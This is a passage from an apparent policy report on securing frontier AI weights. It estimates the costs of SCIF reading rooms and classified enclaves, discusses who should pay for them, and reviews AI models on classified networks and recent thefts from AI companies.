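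The same worksheet can be used to price a reading room. For 500 square feet in the United States, the factors add up to 2.0 if the threat is low and the room needs no shielding, and to 3.2 if the threat is high and the room needs shielding. At the Corps' 2012 price for office space, the extra cost is between $252,000 and $404,000. Assuming building costs have risen by 70 per cent since then, the range today is about $430,000 to $690,000. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the Corps' office price was for a larger space and small spaces usually cost more per square foot.

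*Building AI for classified environments*, a page from the small government contractor Precision Federal, prices a SCIF with two or three workstations and a conference room at $250,000 to $750,000. It gives no source, but the adjusted official range falls within that estimate, towards the top. Two trade estimates are also compatible with the adjusted official range. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives $350 to $1,000 per square foot, while Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones.

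| Source | What it prices | Figure | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers | Extra cost of a 7,500 sq ft SCIF | $429 per sq ft | Official and itemised, but from 2012 |
| Plante Moran | SCIF construction | About $500 per sq ft if large, often over $1,000 if small or complex | Recent, from a consultancy, no workings |
| Area Development | SCIF construction | $350 to $1,000 per sq ft | Trade average, no workings |
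| Precision Federal | A small SCIF | $250,000 to $750,000 | No source, but the official worksheet roughly agrees |

New rules may raise these prices. Area Development reported that ODNI was revising its SCIF directive in 2025 and would probably ask for more protection against radio eavesdropping. In the Corps' worksheet, shielding raises the construction factor from 0.3 to 1.0, which adds about $177 per square foot in 2012 prices. That is less than $90,000 for a 500-square-foot room, so a developer unsure about the new rules could shield the room from the start.

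### Running the room and vetting its readers

Precision Federal estimates that maintenance and monitoring cost $50,000 to $150,000 a year, again without citing a source. The official data cover contractors' total security spending but do not separate out the cost of one small room.

The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection* describes a survey in which officials ask security managers what their company spends each year on security staff, then use the answers to estimate total security costs. The survey covers 3,888 facilities approved to store classified material. Contractors' costs came to roughly $1.49 billion in fiscal year 2017, or about $383,000 per facility, although the cost total and the facility count may not come from exactly the same year.

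That average is probably too high for a reading room. The government puts 3,375 of the facilities in its smallest and simplest category and 21 in its largest, where a single site can employ a whole security department. Officials also use the top of the survey's margin of error, which raises the total. A company with one room can expect to spend less than $383,000 if it needs only a part-time security officer, and about that much if it hires someone full-time and pays for upkeep.

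Vetting costs the company little in fees because government agencies pay for the investigations. The best official total is too unreliable to yield a price per person. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, collects the agencies' figures each year. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) puts spending on clearance investigations at $1.5 billion in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO can't tell whether agencies changed their spending or only how they accounted for it.

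For a company, the main burden of vetting is delay. The average Top Secret case in industry takes 243 days. Someone waiting for access to a reading room can do her ordinary job in the meantime, but a researcher whose work has moved into a classified enclave cannot work until she is cleared, unless the company keeps a second project going outside. The company could avoid this interruption by applying for clearances while the enclave is being built, if officials were willing to sponsor people that early.

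### The missing budget for an enclave

The best-known cost estimate for a frontier-scale enclave comes from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which puts the cost of building full-scale facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. The paper proposes a national programme to make RAND's highest security level available within two to three years. Nevo led the RAND study that defined the level, so the estimate is informed, but it has no breakdown, and it is unclear how many sites the money would buy or whether the figure includes the chips.

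The omission of chips matters a great deal because a company already planning to spend $20 billion on a data centre needs to know how much more it would cost to secure, and it can't work that out from a total for the whole facility. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study, which would look at whether existing sites could be converted and set out detailed construction requirements. That study could produce the missing number. Small pilots like the prototype that IFP recommends would come next, and would start at tens of millions of dollars.

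SCIF prices give a rough idea of what the walls would cost. At Plante Moran's rate for large SCIFs, building a million-square-foot data centre to SCIF standard would cost $500 million, or 2.5 per cent of a $20 billion project. Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on equipment, so even expensive walls are a small part of the total. But the draft SL5 standard also calls for shielded racks and chips that no manufacturer yet sells, and their cost can't be estimated from office builders' prices.

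### A simple cost formula

The main costs fit into one formula:

total cost = building + (yearly running cost × years) + (months of research lost × cost per month)

Almost every input for an enclave has to be an assumption, so the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. The formula is still useful for finding which assumptions matter.

Suppose the company builds a 500-square-foot reading room at $1,000 per square foot and uses it for five years. Each year it spends $100,000 on upkeep, $250,000 on a security officer and $150,000 on the working time of five readers, who each spend 100 hours a year in the room at $300 an hour. Training continues in the company's ordinary buildings, so the company loses no research time.

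$0.5 million + ($0.5 million × 5) + 0 = $3 million

Running costs make up five-sixths of the total. If construction cost twice as much, the total would rise only to $3.5 million, so a developer has little reason to spend months comparing builders' quotes. Reading at a government site would save $1 million in construction and upkeep. The other $2 million pays for people the company would need wherever they read.

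For an enclave, suppose a developer is planning a $20 billion data centre and will use it for five years. The assumptions are:

- Security adds 10 per cent to the price, or $2 billion. The walls account for a quarter of that, and the rest is for shielded racks, special chips and separate networks.
- Running the security costs $300 million a year. This would pay for 600 guards, escorts and engineers at $300,000 each, with $120 million left for testing, repairs and vetting.
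- The site opens three months late, and research then runs 10 per cent slower for five years, which is equivalent to losing another six months. The total loss is nine months.

The cost of a lost month is the hardest number to choose. The low estimate includes only idle equipment. If a $20 billion site loses its value evenly over 60 months, each lost month wastes $333 million. Including lost sales gives a higher estimate. Anthropic took in about $2.72 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If falling a month behind costs a company of that size half a month's revenue, each lost month costs $1.36 billion.

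| | Reading room | Enclave, idle equipment only | Enclave, lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $0.5 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Running for five years | $2.5 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Lost research time | None | $3 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Total | $3 million | $6.5 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Largest term | Running, 83 per cent | Lost time, 46 per cent | Lost time, 78 per cent |

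Lost time is the largest cost in both enclave columns. In the first, which counts only idle equipment, building costs would equal it if the company lost six months in total instead of nine, or if security added 15 per cent to the price instead of 10. In the second, which counts lost sales, building would become the larger cost only if the delay fell to about six weeks.

The assumed slowdown of 10 per cent could easily be too low or too high. Precision Federal writes that adding one software library, a two-line change on an ordinary project, might take two weeks of paperwork in a classified enclave. The firm sells its help with such work, so it may exaggerate the difficulty, but AI researchers make changes like that constantly. A 30 per cent slowdown would lose the company 18 months of work over five years. But if AI agents inside the enclave keep using the chips while people wait for approvals,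 the formula overstates the company's loss.

If the formula is roughly right, a company planning an enclave should worry more about approvals than about construction. At the low value for a lost month, it could spend $300 million on extra code reviewers and still gain overall if they saved it one month. A private enclave has an advantage here because the company can hire those reviewers itself, whereas with a classified enclave it has to wait for government officials to make some decisions.

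### Who pays under present rules

US companies take on security duties through their contracts. When a contract requires access to classified information, the contracting officer must include a clause on security requirements, according to the Department of Defense. The company pays to comply, then tries to recover the money from its government customers.

Federal purchasing rules determine which security costs a company can recover from the government. Allowable costs include guards' wages, depreciation on security equipment and the expense of meeting military requirements. The costs must be reasonable, and the company can charge each contract only for that contract's fair share. The government pays that share directly if the contract reimburses costs, but under a fixed-price contract the company has to include security in its bid and pay for any overrun.

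A developer with no classified contracts has nobody to bill for these costs. A facility clearance doesn't solve this, because a company could get one through a threat-sharing agreement that pays it nothing. The owner of a reading room can cover the cost itself. $3 million over five years is $600,000 a year, which Anthropic took in about every ten minutes in the first half of 2026.

An enclave for a developer's main model protects all of its business, so even a developer with classified contracts could charge the government for only a small share of the cost. If 2 per cent of its work were on contracts that reimburse costs, it might recover $70 million of the $3.5 billion for building and running the enclave. It probably couldn't bill anyone for the slower research. However, an agency that orders a separate government model can pay for all of that model's protection.

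The government also pays for clearance investigations and for the officials who supervise contractors, and it doesn't bill companies for either. DCSA spent over $160 million on this supervision in fiscal year 2025, according to the GAO. That is about $13,000 for each of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities. One more reading room would hardly change the total, but an enclave would add the cost of inspectors who understand AI clusters.

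### Why a company might spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough on security by themselves. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, a hostile state might plant a hidden flaw in a model and save it for a war, and the developer's profits would not suffer in the meantime. Second, companies are under pressure to keep up with rivals that spend less on security.

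To illustrate the first problem with invented numbers, suppose an enclave costs $6.5 billion and lowers the chance of a theft over five years by 30 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. The enclave would save the developer an expected $3 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer wouldn't build it. But it would save the country as a whole an expected $12 billion, so it is worth building. A public subsidy of $3.5 billion, about half the cost, could close the gap, because the developer has reason to pay the remaining $3 billion.

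The weak point is the $30 billion figure. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to get developers to adopt better security, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent showing how a private company's security failure would harm society. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help kill millions would put the figure far higher and approve almost any enclave, while someone who expects a thief to gain a few months of commercial advantage would put it near zero and accept the company's own judgement about what to spend.

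The argument for leaving security to the companies is that they already have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several have published security commitments, and they have the money and the engineers. Mitch and colleagues take this argument seriously but doubt that it holds against the most capable states, because the commitments are voluntary and differ from company to company. Nevo adds that when the proposal was written, Google DeepMind's plan for models that could help cause mass casualties called for only the second of RAND's five security levels, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for comparable dangers. These two RAND sources are not fully independent, because Nevo also advised on the scope and methods of the study by Mitch and colleagues.

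### Making companies pay

Public money or regulation can raise spending on security. Mitch and colleagues studied how seven American security regimes work, including those for nuclear plants, health records, payment cards and classified contracts, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then outlined four approaches for AI developers. The ratings below are theirs, restated so that "high" means a heavy burden. The last column is an inference from their descriptions.

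| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High | The developers |
| Authorisation for developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Those developers, partly through the prices they charge agencies |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | The group's members |
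| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low | Each developer, with the government paying for the help |

In these ratings, more security always comes with an equal or greater burden. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the older regimes had different goals from those an AI regime would have. But the general pattern is believable, because a voluntary scheme with expensive requirements would soon lose its members.

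This matters for enclaves because nearly all the cooperation proposals the White House has adopted belong in the last row. Under NSPM-11, agencies offer help to willing companies. The security rules Congress ordered for Pentagon contractors are closer to the second row. A company can avoid those rules by giving up its Pentagon sales, so compliance can't cost much more than the sales are worth. If the Pentagon bought $500 million a year of a developer's services and compliance cost $1.3 billion a year, the developer would do better to give up the sales.

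Enforced standards would ease the competitive pressure among American companies and cost taxpayers little beyond inspectors' wages, but they wouldn't bind companies abroad. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. The lost months in the cost formula would then be a loss to the country as well as to the company, even if the company paid for them.

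### Shared rooms and research money

Sharing a reading room is an obvious way to save money, and there is a recent precedent. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 created a pilot programme for shared commercial facilities for classified work, according to ISOO's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). The report records a meeting of the government and industry committee on classified contracting, where the industry's spokesman welcomed the programme as a success for small businesses. Precision Federal reports that most small contractors rent time in somebody else's SCIF or use the government's.

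If six AI companies split the construction and upkeep of the room in the example, each would pay about $170,000 over five years instead of $1 million. The biggest developers would barely notice the saving and might prefer the privacy of their own room. The saving would matter more to a small company that tests models for dangerous abilities, or to a start-up with one valuable model and no government sales. Hersman's suggestion that companies contribute in kind would also suit a shared room, since a large developer could lend it a trained security officer.

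Public research funding has the strongest economic case of any subsidy. A chip that keeps weights secret from its host computer would help every developer, but the first company to develop it would pay for the design, while rivals could buy the same chip later. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund such hardware at least until engineers have shown that it works in realistic conditions. Nevo also wants agencies to release some of the government's methods for making equipment tamper-resistant, including methods they have so far withheld.

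Nevo says this research would not slow AI development, because nobody has to use the results straight away. That seems right, since most of the slowdown would come from working inside an enclave, and the research only ensures that a developer could move into one quickly if a model became dangerous enough. The same argument supports a feasibility study and a small pilot, which would cost very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars at stake and could test the slowdown assumed in the formula.

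### A site that the government builds

After the pilots, Nevo proposes that the Pentagon or the Department of Energy lead construction of full-scale sites. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies would help design them. Nevo doesn't settle what developers would pay to use the sites.

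With a public site, the government would pay for security directly, which would solve the cost-recovery problem. It would also avoid paying several companies to build the same thing. But taxpayers could lose money if developers stayed away. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so an empty $20 billion site would waste money much faster than an empty office block. The Department of Energy could reduce that risk by building only the shell, the power supply and the guarded perimeter, and having developers bring their own chips.

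Critics can object that any such subsidy favours the largest firms. Only a handful of companies train models that might need this protection, and they are among the richest start-ups in history. A secure site would also give its tenants scarce electricity and space for chips, which may be worth more to them than the security. Mitch and colleagues raise a similar concern about strict standards, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A subsidy restricted to the leading developers could add to that advantage by helping the firms already best able to meet the standards.

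The objection is strong against giving a company a free data centre but weaker against public help with security. A small firm whose model nobody would steal doesn't need an enclave, and Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and resources. If the small firm later trained a frontier model, it would need more help than an established developer, because it would have less revenue to cover the same fixed costs. So the government could charge every tenant the market price for power and floor space, subsidise only the extra cost of security, and reserve some room for newcomers. In the example, that would limit the subsidy to at most $3.5 billion over five years, compared with more than $20 billion for a site the government equipped and gave away. The government could also require developers to sign leases before construction began, which would show whether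 they wanted the protection enough to accept slower research.

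## What AI systems already running on classified networks show

US agencies already run commercial AI models on classified computers, though nobody has built an enclave for frontier training. Anthropic's models have been on classified networks since June 2024, and OpenAI's weights reached a nuclear weapons laboratory in 2025. These are the closest working examples of a classified enclave, but as far as is publicly known, each holds a copy of a model whose original stays on commercial clusters. The secure network protects what the government adds to the copy and the queries it sends, but it does not protect the original from theft.

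### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (30 January 2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", one of its reasoning models, on it. Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado.

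In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses ChatGPT.

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, described the machine as moving to one. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that o3 was running there. Vox puts the move in August, after a period of general scientific research. If Vox is right, the weights spent their first months at Los Alamos on a closed network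 that was not yet classified.

Either way, the transfer shows that a company can carry a frontier model's weights across an air gap and run it on the other side. The draft SL5 standard relies on similar deliveries between enclaves, but one guarded delivery is much easier than the daily exchanges that training across several sites might need.

OpenAI also promised that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety, and that it would selectively review the nuclear security uses. A company can do this with a small cleared team while most of its staff remain uncleared. It probably needs such a team, because it can't monitor a closed network for misuse from its own offices.

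Little is public about results. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists intended uses such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Gary Grider, who runs its high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This is good evidence that scientists will use a model behind an air gap, but it doesn't show whether their research improved.

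Moving Venado to the secure network also cut off a number of unclassified research projects. According to Vox, this is a big reason the laboratory plans to add two more supercomputers in 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. An AI company that moved a working cluster into an enclave would likewise need other chips outside it to serve its customers.

Los Alamos's experience also suggests the earlier cost estimate for an enclave may be too low. That estimate spread the price of a $20 billion site over five years. Vox reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos, which once lasted five to six years, now last three to five. If the price were spread over three years, each idle month would waste $556 million instead of $333 million.

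### Commercial models on Pentagon networks

In February 2026, only Anthropic's models were available in classified military settings, and the military accessed them through other companies' products, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. The government still had to follow Anthropic's usage policies in those settings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was telling executives that the military wanted AI on its classified and unclassified networks.

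The Pentagon announced more suppliers on 1 May, including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, according to Setty's *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026). The Associated Press counted seven in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026), while Breaking Defense counted eight.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic after their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the military data system that Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier.

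Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He speaks for one side of a lawsuit, so his comparison is weak evidence of the models' quality. But the migration shows that officials can replace one company's model with another's on classified networks within months. Moving the work doesn't by itself delete the old weights from the servers, so a developer's contract should specify who destroys them and who verifies that they are gone.

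The migration continued even after Anthropic won in court. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation and its actions against the company were "illegal and baseless", according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Michael replied that the second designation was still before the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic lost this work but kept its original models and could still train and sell them.

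### How late the models arrive

No public record shows how long it takes to update a model on a classified network. The closest figures are for first installations and for the replacement of Anthropic. Two come from GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for more than three million staff and contractors. The portal is approved for sensitive but unclassified data, so its delays are only a rough guide to delays on classified networks.

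| Change | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | OpenAI announces the agreement, 30 January 2025 | Running on a classified network by 28 August 2025 | Up to 7 months |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Officials say it will soon follow, December 2025 | Available 31 August 2026 | More than 8 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | OpenAI agrees a deal, February 2026 | Available 31 August 2026 | More than 6 months |
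| Replacing Anthropic on classified networks | Hegseth announces the designation, 27 February 2026 | About 90 per cent complete on 10 September 2026 | More than 6 months, unfinished |

Security checks account for only part of this time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports "months of security testing" before ChatGPT's approval, but negotiations and technical work may have added to the wait. Later updates should be faster because the contract and the approved computers already exist, but each update to an air-gapped system still needs a new delivery of weights and probably new tests.

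A delay this long matters when models improve quickly. IFP estimates the American lead over China at about eight months. If every new model reached a classified network that late, the government's most sensitive work would depend on AI about as good as China's newest.

A company training inside its own enclave would already have its newest model there, but software, data and spare parts from outside would arrive late.

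Features can also arrive late. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home with Claude would take four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil had no agents and no way for other programs to call its models. This is one person's impression of an unclassified system, so it can't be used as an estimate for an enclave. But the official's complaint is about missing tools rather than physical security.

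### Training and testing on classified computers

All these systems run models that have already been trained. A model can read a secret report and answer questions about it without any change to its weights, so it learns nothing permanent. The Pentagon plan reported in March 2026 to train copies of companies' models on classified data would go further by changing the copies' weights.

According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would access it only rarely and with clearances. Officials wanted to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the same plan. Both accounts rely on one MIT Technology Review article, which cited a defence official, so they do not confirm each other. It is unclear whether any training on classified data has begun.

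The plan could test whether a few cleared engineers can keep a training run going, which is one part of running an enclave. When a run fails at a commercial data centre, the company can call on whoever knows the problem best, but at an accredited one it can call only on people with clearances, and the Pentagon seems to want few of them. Each time the developer releases a better model, the Pentagon would also have to train a new copy or keep using the old one, because a copy trained on secrets can't go back to the company for improvement.

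Classified testing is a smaller step. Agreements made in May 2026 let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, evaluate developers' models in classified settings. Anthropic and the Department of Energy had already done this in 2024. Testers need such a setting when their questions are secret. For instance, an expert testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may have to ask about details the government has never published, which would be unsafe to type into a commercial chatbot.

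Testing of this kind gives a developer a practical use for a reading room. If a classified test finds a dangerous ability, the full result may be classified too, and someone at the company needs to be able to read it. An uncleared safety team might hear only that the model failed, while a cleared colleague could learn which kind of question it answered too well and help design a safeguard. The test does little to protect the weights, though, because the company keeps its own copy of its newest model even if the government also has one for a few weeks before release.

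The larger government sites remain on paper. Officials do not appear to have published the roadmap for them that NSPM-11 ordered.

### Protecting a copy

To see how little a secure copy helps the original, suppose that a foreign state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model from the developer's commercial servers in a given year, and a 1 per cent chance of stealing it from a classified network. If the two risks are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

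1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8 per cent.

Making the classified network perfectly secure would lower the total risk only to 20 per cent, while halving the risk at the commercial servers would lower it to 10.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but halving the commercial risk helps more whenever the commercial servers are much easier to steal from.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that spies have more reason to attack the laboratories' industry partners as the laboratories themselves become harder to penetrate. Spies may get the data they want from those partners without breaking into the laboratories. The paper cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen digital keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. The same reasoning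 applies to model weights. A thief who wanted o3 did not need to break into Los Alamos, because OpenAI was running the same model for its customers.

Keeping the copy on a classified network still protects a great deal of sensitive government information. Weapons designers' questions could reveal which parts of a warhead worry them, and those questions stay on the closed network. A copy trained on classified data also contains information that the original lacks. A spy who wants American military secrets would therefore target the copy rather than the original, and an air gap is a sensible defence against that.

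CSIS also warns of a danger that applies to any AI enclave at a nuclear laboratory. If hackers seeking commercial AI secrets broke into systems near the weapons work, US officials might think they were preparing an attack on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more harshly than they would for ordinary theft. This might deter some thieves, but it could also turn industrial espionage into a military crisis. Nevo's proposal to have the Pentagon or the Department of Energy lead the construction of large AI sites should account for this risk. Building a site well away from the weapons laboratories would avoid much of the confusion.

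### Frontier training remains untried

Venado is small compared with planned AI data centres. It has 3,480 of Nvidia's superchips, 920 of which contain only ordinary processors. Even at a generous 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 5 megawatts. The low end of the projection that IFP cites for a single training run in 2030 is 4 gigawatts, more than 700 times as much. Los Alamos has shown that engineers can power and cool a large computer on a classified network, but not that they can do so for hundreds of thousands of chips in a shielded building.

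The difference in how people work may matter more than the difference in size. A scientist at Los Alamos queries a model whose weights stay the same, while researchers developing a new model rewrite the training code, inspect the weights and restart failed runs, often several times a day. No public example shows how much the draft SL5 standard's rules on testing and signing code would slow that work.

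Neither Venado nor Maven tests a cap on outgoing data. Venado's users, for example, are already on the classified network, so its answers can stay there.

It is also uncertain whether a frontier developer could staff a classified facility. Los Alamos has around 18,000 employees and has done secret work since the Second World War, so a large scientific organisation can operate under strict security. But people who join a weapons laboratory expect security checks, whereas a frontier developer would be imposing them on researchers it hired under different terms.

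The Pentagon's training plan could provide some of the missing evidence if it goes ahead. Officials could publish how long they took to approve a change to the training code and how many cleared engineers each run needed, without revealing anything about the classified data. Both figures would help a developer estimate how much research time it would lose by working in an enclave.

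## What thefts and leaks show about each design

Nobody is publicly known to have tried to steal a frontier model from a classified enclave. But hackers and employees have taken secrets from AI companies that had no enclave, and cleared insiders have taken secrets from intelligence facilities that had many of an enclave's defences. These cases give some idea of when a classified warning would have helped and when an enclave would have stopped the loss.

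### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report based on two unnamed sources. OpenAI therefore lost some algorithmic secrets but no weights.

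OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and, as far as they knew, was a private person whom no foreign state had sent. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it found the intrusion.

A classified warning probably wouldn't have helped, since intelligence agencies had little reason to watch a lone hacker. A cleared company's duty to report possible espionage to the FBI might have helped more, because agents could have checked whether the hacker really was working alone. But executives who were sure this was not espionage might have decided the duty did not apply.

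An enclave for algorithmic secrets would have kept the forum out of a remote hacker's reach. If the enclave had held only weights, the forum would have stayed on the ordinary network and the hacker would have taken the same material. The breach therefore supports building the first kind, although it is larger and more disruptive.

In July 2025, a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Warnings about foreign spies would not have prevented this. An isolated network would have made the leaked access useless to outsiders, but a classified enclave would also give more government officials the chance to make such mistakes.

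### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its AI models. The pages described Google's custom chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Ding uploaded the material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another.

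Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which got them past Google's software for catching data leaks. This account comes from the 2024 indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022. During a later trip, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he would appear to be at work.

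Google learned of the uploads only after he resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later its security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. He had presented himself at an investor conference there as the chief executive of a Chinese company. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that Google then searched his network history and found the uploads. The first was by then 19 months old. Thiergart cites the case as a bad sign for the industry, because most people regard Google as one of its leaders in security.

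An agency watching Chinese AI start-ups might have noticed that Ding, a Google engineer, was among their managers. The first company offered him a job about three weeks after his first upload, so a warning that summer could have prevented most of the theft. A warning after the Beijing conference would have come too late. By then Ding had announced his second job to a room full of investors, and Google could have looked for public signs like that without a clearance.

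An air-gapped network would have blocked Ding's uploads, so he would have had to photograph 2,000 pages in a building that bans phones, or carry them out. He might have remembered the most useful ideas, but his company planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, which takes far more detail than anyone can memorise. A classified enclave would ordinarily have excluded him because he was a permanent resident rather than a citizen. A private enclave might have admitted him, and because he wrote software for the supercomputers, he would have worked on its core systems.

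In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended while uploading the files, but some of the prosecution's best evidence, such as his application to a Chinese government talent programme, dated from months later.

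On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too light. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

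### A microphone behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Somebody had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI called the device sophisticated. The FBI identified it as a $14 hobbyist circuit board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

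OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. Security staff had also found an unattended bag containing his wallet, ID and a second recorder, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, the only charge against him, and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

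OpenAI said it had no indication that its former engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The alleged loss was of spoken information. Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, with AI-generated transcripts of some. They also say he apparently uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026)). The device behind the television had been there only since about 28 September. If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI found that device within two days but had missed several weeks of earlier recording.

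It is unclear whether any government was involved. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had urged Alfozan to come home and join an AI initiative, and that agents arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). But in November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage. When Judge Alex Tse granted bail on 24 November, he said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke his bail (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

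If an agency had known that someone abroad was recruiting Alfozan, it could have warned OpenAI, but the warning would have been of little use without his name. If OpenAI had been told only that Saudi Arabia was trying to recruit its engineers, it could have done little except treat every Saudi employee as a suspect.

An enclave would have helped only if the executives had met inside it. SCIF rules ban personal electronics, and Alfozan, a green card holder, could not have held a clearance. But an enclave built around a data centre would not normally include an executive conference room, where people discuss partnerships and strategy as well as research.

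The case also matters for reading rooms, because a company that receives secrets needs somewhere safe to discuss them even if it trains its models in ordinary buildings. According to prosecutors, executives met government officials in the bugged room around the time the device was there. Nothing suggests that they discussed classified information, but if a head of security had unlawfully repeated a classified warning there, the recorder could have captured it and exposed the government's source.

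Companies are already restricting access to parts of their offices. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures borrow some features of a private enclave, but a turnstile would not have stopped an employee who already worked in the building.

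### Applicants with false identities

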